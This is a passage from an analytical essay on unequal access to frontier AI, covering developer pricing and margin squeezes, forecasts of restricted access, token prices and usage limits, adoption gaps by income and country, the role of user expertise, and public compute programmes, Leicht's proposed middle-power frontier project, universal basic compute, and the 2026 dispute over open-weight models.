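| The developer | $40 | $20 profit |
| A company that rents the model | $100 | $40 loss |
| A company with an open-weight model at $1 per million tokens | $20 | $40 profit |

Economists call the second row a *margin squeeze*. The renting company can be as well run as its rival and still lose money on every heavy user, because the rival sets its largest cost. The company can avoid this by using an open-weight model, as in the third row, if the model is good enough. Cursor did this by building on Moonshot's models. The developer also has a reason not to squeeze too hard. If the company pays $100 for tokens that cost $40 to produce, the developer earns $60, three times what it would earn by winning the subscriber for itself. It gains from the squeeze only if it expects to charge more later, or if the customer would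 have left anyway.

### Will access become scarce?

Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects restrictions like these to become normal. He gives three reasons, and thinks that each strengthens the others.

The first reason developers restrict access is security. A model that can help attackers will go to defenders first and to everyone else later. Distillation is another reason, since a developer cannot easily recover its research costs if others can copy a model within six months. Leicht expects developers to respond with identity checks and tighter access, even if the government never asks them to.

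Developers' second advantage is compute. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could be used for something else. Leicht concludes that a large group of willing buyers has less bargaining power than it would in ordinary software. Last year's capability gets cheap but the newest model stays expensive, so falling prices don't solve this.

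A developer should sell time on a chip only while customers pay more than its own staff could gain from using it. If customers pay $3 for an hour that is worth $2 to the company's researchers, the company sells it. If a better model raises the research value to $4, the company keeps the hour unless customers offer more than that. They may well, since the better model is also worth more to them. Customers therefore don't lose access because of scarcity alone, but they do if AI becomes more valuable for building AI than for everything else, or if they can't afford the new price.

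Leicht's third reason is state interest. Once officials control early access for security reasons, they can use it for other purposes, such as trade negotiations. An intelligence agency might also want time to exploit flaws before anyone fixes them. Leicht cites early media reports that the National Security Agency had already used Mythos for offensive operations. He expects a new model to go first to the security services, then to trusted American firms, then to customers who clear strict checks, and finally to the public through limited products. He expects the next model to have entered this sequence by the time everyone has unrestricted use of the current one.

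Leicht worries most about countries without a frontier developer. They could keep getting richer and still lose influence because others grow much faster. In contests such as cyberdefence and trading, a model that is merely good enough would not protect them. He wants these countries to offer American companies cheap power for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. A company that broke its promise would then lose the electricity for a data centre it had spent heavily to build.

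Events since June partly support Leicht's forecast. The unpublished rules and the refusals to Britain's testers fit it well. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2, its most capable model for technical work, for general use, so very strong models are still sold without restriction. Leicht also thought that Chinese companies were giving up on open-weight models, yet Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

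Developers have strong reasons to keep selling. OpenAI and Anthropic need the revenue to pay for chips and their next models, and refusing customers would help their rivals. This is a good argument against the claim that they will stop selling altogether, but a weaker one against the claim that they will delay customers' access by a few weeks. Such delays cost little revenue and may even help a company that sells early access to its largest customers.

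For most work, such as the clinic's letters, a delay also does the user little harm. Law firms that advise businesses still take the risk seriously. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* of a new dependency for companies that rely on frontier models without building them. Much of that risk comes from losing a model without notice. A company can cope far better with a suspension like the one in June if it has already tested a second model.

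People can benefit from a model they are not allowed to use, which strengthens the case for staged release. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 partners is at most 0.1% of that number. The rest depend on the partners' fixes, and a company with custom-built software gets no fix for it from anyone else. The partners' head start is also temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

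### Which advantages could someone reverse?

Some advantages come from decisions rather than the size of anyone's data centre, so someone could end them quickly without buying more chips. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so a partner's extra access comes from a decision about safeguards. The government withdrew its June controls, and Anthropic could delete the clause against training competing models.

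Still, there are reasons to keep some of these restrictions. Offering Mythos 5 to everybody would give criminals access to it, and a developer that allowed distillation would have less time to earn back what it spent on training. The partner list and the secrecy of the rules are easier to change without much risk. Officials could publish the conditions for becoming a trusted partner without publishing the classified tests, and developers could promise businesses a minimum notice period before cutting them off.

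Other advantages depend on resources. Only a company that can afford to train a frontier model can use one early, and no company can serve every customer at full length without enough chips. Owning the model also gives the developer a cost advantage over companies that rent it, although the developer decides how much of that advantage to pass on.

Concentration also makes each decision matter more. One directive and one request kept ordinary customers from using either Anthropic's newest model or OpenAI's from 26 to 30 June. If twenty companies had been selling models of that quality, the same two interventions would have left customers with eighteen other sellers.

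## Do price, usage limits and skill divide users?

When a model is on general sale, two people can still get very different results from it, because one may be able to pay for far more use or be much better at using it. Money matters most to people who want a lot of the best model, and least to people who want a fixed level of capability, because that gets cheaper every year.

### Two prices

In June 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3. In February 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* documents this 600-fold fall, which means the price halved about every six months. The price of a fixed capability has at times fallen even faster. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens in March 2023, and less than two years later Gemini 2.0 Flash beat it on most benchmarks at 1/300 of the price, a rate of halving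 about every three months.

The paper also fits a separate curve to each price tier. Prices halved about every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier (models under $0.50 per million input tokens) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. The curve for the cheapest tier is a loose fit, explaining only 19% of the variation. Among flagship models, which cost more than $5, the curve explains only 3%, so there is no clear trend.

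Because the tiers are defined by price, they also understate how far prices have fallen. A new model that offers last year's flagship performance for $2 goes into the middle tier, so it doesn't lower the flagship average, which can never drop below $5.

Recent list prices avoid this problem, and they don't show a steady fall for the top models either. The prices below come from OpenAI and Anthropic, except those for GPT-5.5 (Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*), GPT-6 Luna (Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra (TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*).

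| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | $30 | $180 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

GPT-5.5 cost roughly twice as much as the model it replaced six weeks earlier, and Astra's input price was double GPT-5.5's. But Astra was much cheaper than GPT-5.5 Pro, so whether the top price rose or fell in 2026 depends on which model counts as the top. The gap between top and bottom is clearer, since OpenAI's best model in October cost 100 times as much per token as Luna.

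The price per token alone doesn't determine what a job costs, as the comparison of Kimi K3 with Fable 5 showed. OpenAI argues that Astra offsets some of its price by needing fewer tokens and fewer retries, but customers have to test that claim on their own work.

AI developers charge more for faster output. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price. OpenAI charges double for a fast mode on GPT-6.2 Astra and triple for an "ultrafast" one, but gives a 50% discount to customers who submit work in batches and wait. A million tokens of Astra output can therefore cost $20, $40, $80 or $120, and the ultrafast price doubles to $240 from March 2027. A clinic can get the lowest rate by summarising its letters overnight, but a bank responding to an attack can't wait for batch processing.

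### Turning money into better answers

Users can also get more out of a model by spending more on inference. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, have it attempt the same problem many times, or split a job among many copies working together.

The value of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a correct answer, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

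1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a model that succeeds 20% of the time:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Average number of attempts if the user stops at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 89% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 99% | 4.9 |

A model that usually fails on a single attempt usually succeeds when given ten attempts at once, at ten times the cost. Running the ten attempts one after another costs less than half as much as running them at once, but takes longer.

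The calculation fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose it has a 40% chance of solving each of half the problems on any attempt, and no chance of solving the others. It still averages 20% on a first attempt, but ten attempts at each problem would solve only about 50% of them, and a thousand would solve hardly any more.

It also fails if the user can't tell which answer is right. Programmers can test code, but they have no equivalent test for a business plan. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. With up to ten attempts, the user gets a correct answer 69% of the time and a wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

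Repeated attempts can help people with little money too. A cheap model that succeeds 20% of the time needs only about four attempts to match a model that succeeds 60% of the time, so at a hundredth of the price per attempt, it costs about 4% as much. But if the cheap model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, it needs more than 900 and costs about nine times as much. Repeated attempts with a weak model are therefore a good substitute for a strong model on moderately hard problems, but not on problems the weak model can barely solve.

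Teams of agents can cost far more. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. If 1,000 subagents each wrote 100,000 tokens, the output alone would cost $4,000 at list price, the same as 200 months of a $20 subscription. Anthropic also reports most of the model's benchmark scores at its highest effort setting, so customers who use lower settings to save money probably won't get the advertised results.

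The developers' own staff are among the heaviest users. At OpenAI, the median researcher generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists a similar finding from October, that the researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI pays only its own costs for those tokens, while a university group pays the list price. The growth doesn't show how much the research improved, and few outsiders could afford to match that usage to find out.

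### Subscriptions and usage limits

Most people use AI through an app and never see a price per token. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in 18. Paying affects both which model people get and how much they can use it. According to Yotta Labs, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra on its $100 and $200 monthly plans and its business plans, with a limit on messages. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its paid plans.

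Paying subscribers can also run out of usage. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes a $20 ChatGPT plan whose subscribers must wait several hours, or even days, once they have used up their allowance. The $100 plan has five times the allowance.

A flat fee can't cover unlimited use of expensive chips. At list prices, $20 buys two million output tokens from GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's everyday model, or half a million from GPT-6.2 Astra. A chip shortage raised rental prices in 2026, which makes generous limits harder to offer. More efficient models help offset this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models need fewer output tokens, so subscribers can finish more work within the same limits.

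Large companies have the same problem. SemiAnalysis reports that Uber spent its annual budget for two coding agents in four months, and that companies have begun to ration tokens.

O'Malley expects the consequences to grow. If AI agents eventually manage people's money and negotiate with the government over their benefits, people with more money will be able to buy more thinking, and the poor will have to do without. Falling prices are a strong answer to this worry for tasks such as a benefits claim, since a model that handles the claim well today will probably cost very little in two years. The worry is more serious where people compete. If a landlord's agent can spend $200 on a dispute and the tenant's can spend $2, cheaper tokens help both, but the landlord can still buy 100 times as many.

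### Who uses AI, and how much

Price can't explain most of the gap between people who use AI and people who don't, because basic chatbots are free. In March 2026, 49% of the American adults Ipsos (2026) surveyed had not used any AI service in the previous week. Axios suggests that most people don't know what to do with frontier AI even when it's free.

Income still makes a difference. Epoch AI pooled three waves of the same poll, with about 5,000 respondents, and sorted each service's weekly users by household income.

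| Service | Users in households earning $100,000 or more | Users in households earning under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 64% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 17% |
| Google Gemini | 56% | 20% |
| Grok | 56% | 22% |
| Meta AI | 37% | 32% |
| All American adults | 50% | 24% |

Half of all adults live in the richer households, so these shares imply that they are about 1.5 times as likely as other adults to use ChatGPT in a given week, and four times as likely to use Claude. They are less likely than other adults to use Meta AI, which is built into free social apps. Only 201 respondents used Claude, so its figures are less certain. The table doesn't show that anyone was priced out, because people in well-paid office jobs may have more use for a coding assistant.

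The gap in AI use between countries is growing by one measure and nearly constant by another. Microsoft adjusts its own product data to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Its figures for 2025 are from *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and its latest are from *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
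|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |

AI use in the South has been growing at almost the same percentage rate as in the North, although Microsoft emphasises the widening difference between them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. Fast relative growth is easier from a low starting point, and the difference in percentage points can still widen.

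Countries that lead in developing AI don't necessarily lead in using it. The United States is home to most of the leading developers but ranked only 21st for AI use, at 31.3%, in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The Ipsos survey suggests that about half of American adults use AI every week, so Microsoft's method may undercount users in some countries.

Claude use is less evenly spread. An early report from Anthropic found that Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher income per head had 0.7% higher use on average, so one ten times as rich would have about five times the use. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes the company's later claim that income explains uneven adoption well. By February 2026 the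 top 20 countries had 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% three months earlier, according to Anthropic (2026). American states were converging, but at the latest pace would take another five to nine years to reach roughly equal use.

People who pay the same price also use very different amounts of AI. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares subscribers on the $20 plan by how many tokens the model spends reasoning for them. A user at the 95th percentile gets seven times as many as the median user, and OpenAI's own employees average 15 times as many as a typical subscriber. Averages are highest in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI points out that $20 is a larger share of income there, so those who pay it may be unusually keen.

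Use is even more concentrated among programmers. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of Cursor's users consume nearly two thirds of all tokens. If that distribution were a pure power law, its tail exponent would be about 1.2, close to that of the 80/20 rule. Among the heaviest users, 40% started a new agent while at least two others were running, compared with 3% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

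Business spending looks even more unequal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports that 1% of customers account for 80% of enterprise revenue at both companies. But some of these customers resell the models. Cursor and GitHub Copilot alone brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and each serves many programmers, so spending is less unequal among end users than among direct customers.

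The gap between companies appears to be widening quickly. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* finds that in June 2026 the top 10% of its business customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical ones, up from 2.6 times in January, although all had access to the same models. OpenAI re-ranks the companies every month, so the top 10% in June may not be the same companies as in January.

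Token use also doesn't measure results. SemiAnalysis describes an internal ranking at Meta where employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some had agents do hours of pointless research just to move up. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the fine print of OpenAI's research, revenue per employee had no significant association with AI use. Because the revenue figures predate the AI use, they can't show whether AI made companies more productive, but they do count against the idea that the heaviest users were already the most productive companies.

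### Who gains most from AI assistance?

Most early experiments found that the gains from AI were more equal than they would be if it helped everyone by the same percentage, which would give the best workers the largest absolute gains. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) summarizes several of these experiments, including three field experiments in companies where an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by 26%, with the gains concentrated among less experienced developers. Studies of writing and customer support also found that AI narrowed the gaps between workers. Other research found that the gains were limited to tasks the technology already handled well.

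Companies tend to hire people with similar education for a given job, so experiments inside them can miss larger differences. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Gálvez and Lombardi instead recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 online. They randomly gave some participants an AI assistant and paid everyone according to how well they solved a workplace-style business problem. Participants did better with the assistant, and those with less education gained substantially more.

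Weaker workers may also choose to use AI more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of a field experiment at Alibaba, divided fairly new customer-service agents into five groups by their earlier customer ratings. The lowest-rated group used the AI tool 39.3% of the time and the highest-rated group 18.3%.

But a chatbot mostly helps people who can judge its answers. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with either traditional materials or a language model. Average performance rose with the model. People who were good at drawing out, filtering and verifying its answers gained a great deal, but those who were bad at it gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who would benefit. Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject as well made their results more equal.

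Agents might favour experts more, since the user has to specify a whole job and then check it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study so far, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's understanding of the task from the transcript, and separate classifiers checked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests.

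| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Each instruction from an expert also led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Training as a programmer mattered much less than understanding the problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

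This doesn't reverse the earlier findings, because those experiments compared people with and without AI, while Anthropic compared experts with novices who all had it. If novices would have succeeded 1% of the time on their own and experts 25%, success rates of 15% and 33% would mean that novices gained 14 points and experts only eight, though experts would still be ahead. If experts would have succeeded only 10% of the time on their own, they would have gained more than novices. Finding out which group gained more would require a comparison group that worked without the agent.

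The expertise ratings are also a weakness, because Claude based them partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons could therefore have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and subject, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

Anthropic emphasizes subject knowledge, while Anand and Idan found that prior knowledge didn't matter, but the two may be measuring overlapping skills. Anthropic rates users higher for giving precise instructions and knowing what to verify, which is close to what Anand and Idan call competence with AI. A complete beginner would be at a disadvantage on either measure, but in Anthropic's data most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so users don't need to become experts to get most of it.

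Some of the skill probably comes with practice. People who had used Claude for at least six months had success rates three to five percentage points higher than newer users, depending on which other differences Anthropic controlled for. The longer-term users may have been more capable to begin with, though, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. The gap seems small enough for newcomers to close.

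For people with less education, the benefit of AI depends partly on keeping access to it. After the main task, Gálvez and Lombardi took the assistant away and gave everyone another exercise. Less educated participants who had used AI kept part of their improvement, but a sizeable education gap returned. A usage limit that cuts people off halfway through a job could therefore most hurt those who benefit most from AI.

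## Can public computing and open models widen access?

Governments can help people who cannot pay for enough AI by lending them computing time or funding a model for them, and developers can help by publishing a model's weights. A few of these measures would reduce the leading developers' share of AI resources. Most would barely change that share but would raise the minimum available to everyone else, and that minimum may be enough for a clinic or a student.

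### Public computers

The US National AI Research Resource connects researchers and students with computers, data and models from federal agencies and private companies. The National Science Foundation reports that its pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. Its budget is tiny by the industry's standards. Bruch (2026) describes a $35 million award, spread over five years, for a centre to run the programme. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $35 million every six hours. This comparison somewhat understates the programme's resources, because the award pays for staff and coordination and the computing comes from elsewhere. But some of that computing comes from more than 25 private partners, including large technology companies, so the programme partly depends on the firms whose advantage it is supposed to offset.

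Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that Isambard-AI in Bristol, the main machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, had about 5,448 Nvidia chips. Each chip contains one H100-generation processor, so the machine has roughly 5,450 H100-equivalents. Researchers, start-ups and small firms in Britain can use the Resource for free, according to DSIT (2026), the government's technology department.

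In July 2026, the European Union invited bids for a much larger project of up to seven AI "gigafactories", at a total cost of about €30 billion. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* reports that four would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three would have 40,000 to 100,000, which adds up to between 220,000 and 600,000. The table assumes that each new chip equals 2.5 H100s.

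| Programme | Approximate H100-equivalents | Relative to OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, running now | 5,450 | 0.3% |
| British resource after its planned expansion, 2030 | 110,000–130,000 | 6–7% |
| Seven EU gigafactories, about 2028 | 550,000–1,500,000 | 32–86% |

The last two rows overstate the programmes' relative size, since they compare future machines with OpenAI's past compute. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU body in charge, expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to start operating within 18 months of that. If OpenAI's compute only doubles each year until mid-2028, the gigafactories together will have 6–15% as much. Britain's twentyfold expansion over five years equals 1.8-fold growth a year. Both OpenAI's compute and the world's grew much faster than that in 2025, while Isambard-AI's chip count stayed the same from July 2025 to April 2026.

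India subsidises time on chips that private companies own. According to government figures from late 2025, the programme offers about 38,000 chips of various types at roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. This lowers the price for start-ups without requiring the state to build a data centre, but the programme has only a small fraction of the chips that one leading developer uses.

Even so, a small share of OpenAI's compute can be enough for serious work. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, Isambard-AI could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about a month, and a run of 10^26 operations in about a year and a half. A British team could therefore train a large model if it had the whole machine to itself, though everybody else would have to wait. Most researchers would benefit more modestly, by testing ideas and adapting existing models without paying commercial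 rates. This access is adequate for research and gives newcomers some help in open competition, but it falls far short of equal resources.

The European plan may do less for people without money than its size suggests. Eighteen member states will join the EU in buying computing time from the sites, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. These guaranteed purchases are meant to attract more than €20 billion from private investors, who will want paying customers for the remaining time. The Brussels think tank CEPS raises a different worry in the subtitle of its *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* (2025), that the sites could become "cathedrals in the desert". Europe has few companies that could fill a data centre with training runs, and building one doesn't by itself create a frontier developer.

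### Publicly funded models

Switzerland has gone further than lending out chips. Mozilla reports that a public consortium there trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Anyone can therefore check what the model was trained on, which is impossible with most open-weight models.

According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 chips for a total of about 6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by DeepSeek's published costs, this would cost about $12 million. That estimate covers only the final training run, not failed experiments, salaries or work on the data.

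By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5, while *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes years in which countries outside the United States and China failed to get close to the frontier. So chips were not the only thing holding public projects back. Training methods, and perhaps distillation, may have mattered too.

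Adapting someone else's open-weight model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION project took a nine-billion-parameter Google model and trained it further on Southeast Asian languages, using eight H100 chips for about a week. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $2,700. A 70-billion-parameter version took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly one eightieth of what Apertus needed. For speakers of Lao or Khmer, which many global models handle poorly, this may do more for adequate access than another general-purpose model would. The hard part was checking whether it worked, because some of these languages had no good tests and the team had to write them. The approach also depends on other developers continuing to publish strong models.

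Governments can buy access instead. Lu and colleagues point out that renting a model is the fastest option and requires almost no hardware. Commercial developers replace their models within months to a year, so a government that builds its own has to keep retraining it or lose its users. Buyers can also keep sensitive records on their own systems. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, uses a purchased model to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter while keeping its data in a private database.

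Buyers risk the supplier raising the price, changing the model or stopping the service. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several suppliers and a mixture of bought and built models. This advice is sound for routine work, because a slightly weaker model is good enough as a backup.

### A frontier model for $500 billion

Leicht's plan is for a case where a backup is not enough. If frontier AI determines economic and military power, and Washington can withdraw access without warning, then allied *middle powers*, prosperous countries without a frontier developer, would need one of their own. He suggests starting with the EU, Canada and Australia and inviting Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, but stresses that this figure is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

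| Item | Cost (billions) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in secure data centres | $275–300 |
| Compensation for households, industries and host regions, to keep public support | $80 |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American companies | $65 |
| Existing AI companies | $25 |
| Borrowed and rented compute until the data centres open | $25 |
| Energy and power grids | $13 |
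| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 |

At 2.5 H100s each, those chips equal 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the five leading developers had together at the end of 2025. Leicht expects a major American laboratory to have about as much computing power by the time the project is finished. The project would be the only public measure large enough to add a competitor at the frontier.

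The coalition's $125 billion a year is two and a half times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make more than $700 billion in capital investments that year, and concludes that no coalition can match that dollar for dollar. But the coalition would only have to match one developer, and it wouldn't need to serve billions of customers at first.

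The politics are much harder. The project needs American chips and, at first, American coding agents, and the US government could block both. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield": the coalition would threaten to withhold the Dutch lithography machines and other supplies that American chipmakers depend on. That would use up the members' best leverage to protect a single bet. The United States could also offer one member a good deal to leave. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht adds that every six months of delay would raise the price by about $100 billion and that probably no treasury would agree to pay its share today, and he expects the project not to happen.

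guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that the same countries could pool their bargaining power to negotiate access to American models. Both strategies need a coalition that holds together, but if this one fell apart, its members wouldn't have spent $500 billion. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise argue that middle powers should compete on putting frontier AI to use.

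The EU, Canada and Australia have roughly 520 million people, so the project would cost about $960 per person. The same money would buy every resident a $20 monthly subscription for four years. The subscriptions would help people immediately, but they would be worthless in the emergency that the project is for.

Leicht dismisses a cheaper compromise, a public developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that countries should import American models if they remain on sale, and that a second-best model won't help if they don't. This seems too absolute. The June shutdown lasted only 18 days, and a country facing a similar interruption would be glad to have a six-month-old model. The prospect of having one would also strengthen its position when negotiating a contract. Leicht is probably right that such a model would not be enough in an all-out military contest.

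### A share of compute for everyone

OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might one day receive "universal basic compute", a share of an advanced model's computing power that they could use, sell or donate to research. Taken literally, as an equal division of all AI chips, his idea is the only proposal here that would make resources equal.

An equal share of the world's AI compute would be very small. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Divided among 8.2 billion people, 20 million comes to 0.0024 each, or the use of one H100 for three and a half minutes a day. At $2 an hour, that is worth about $3.50 a month. At list prices, this would buy 7 million output tokens from GPT-6 Luna,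 enough for a good deal of everyday help, or 88,000 from Claude Fable 5.2, enough for a few long answers.

That calculation also leaves no chips for training. About 12 million people would have to pool their entire shares to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, and whoever organised them would control a very large computer. Frontier training requires concentrated compute regardless of who owns it, so it is difficult to have both perfectly equal resources and frontier models.

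A smaller allotment alongside the existing industry would avoid this problem but create others. Compute is little use without a model, and a model's owner could charge more once everybody had an allowance to spend. If people can sell their share, many of the poorest will sensibly sell it to someone richer, and the scheme becomes a small cash payment. If they can't sell it, people with no use for AI gain nothing. Cash would usually serve people better, unless chips are so scarce that money can't buy access.

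An allotment would help least in contests. In the earlier example of the landlord and the tenant, an extra $3.50 for each side cuts the landlord's advantage from 100:1 to about 37:1. The tenant may well get a competent letter with it, but the landlord still gets far more attempts.

### Meta's case for distributing superintelligence

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offers a commercial version of the same idea in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that AI becomes dangerous when a few institutions control it and safer when everyone has it, because people with competing interests keep one another in check. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court without deserving to, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today.

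The argument works only if the lawyers are about equally good. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for people who want to buy more compute, which he says will guarantee "the lowest price possible". But an auction gives scarce compute to the highest bidders. If 1,000 chip-hours are for sale and customers want 1,500, the price rises until a third of the demand drops out. A clinic that can wait until night may get a lower price, but a tenant with a hearing the next morning has to outbid a bank. Free versions raise the minimum level of access, but the auction still favors customers with more money.

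Zuckerberg also writes that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable". If so, people who rely on older open-weight models are at a disadvantage, even if they are much better off than with no model. He commits Meta to publishing only some of its models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta opened Muse Glimmer, which Meta described as one of the best models of its size, and promised a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

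In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Ellen Goodman (2026) argues that personal agents cannot make people independent while a few companies own the chips that run them. Those companies would still decide how much compute the public gets and on what terms, and Zuckerberg's answer amounts to "trust us". Goodman cites Epoch AI's ownership figures but describes Meta as trying to catch up with four companies that own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's figure is 71% for five companies, including Meta. The correction strengthens her argument, because Zuckerberg runs one of the companies with the power she describes.

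Goodman is right that publishing weights does not redistribute chips. It does weaken the developer's control over its own model, because competing hosts can offer the model too. But many of those hosts rent chips from the largest cloud companies, so the competition does not extend to the supply of chips, which is what worries her.

Compute also limits what people do with open-weight models. In the survey behind Mozilla's report, 27% of 1,411 developers named high infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge, making it the most common one, while only 17% complained about the models' performance. Projects with open models reached regular use 12 percentage points less often than projects with closed ones. Cost may not be the main reason for that gap, because teams that gave up on open models complained about cost no more than teams that stayed, but were more likely to mention the work of running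 the models. A public computing service that also maintained the software would therefore help more than one that only provided chips.

Goodman's own remedy is to make the owners of compute serve all customers on fair terms, as governments have long required of telephone networks.

### The 2026 fight over open models

Open weights can widen access only where people may lawfully use them. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the US government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials who feared harm to innovation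 had stopped several similar plans the year before.

Companies on both sides of the dispute had commercial interests at stake. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closed models compete with the Chinese ones, pressed for restrictions on national security grounds. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the two of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. In public, OpenAI took a softer position, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies signed an open letter against broad restrictions, according to Miller (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. Nvidia gains when more companies can run models, because it sells them chips.

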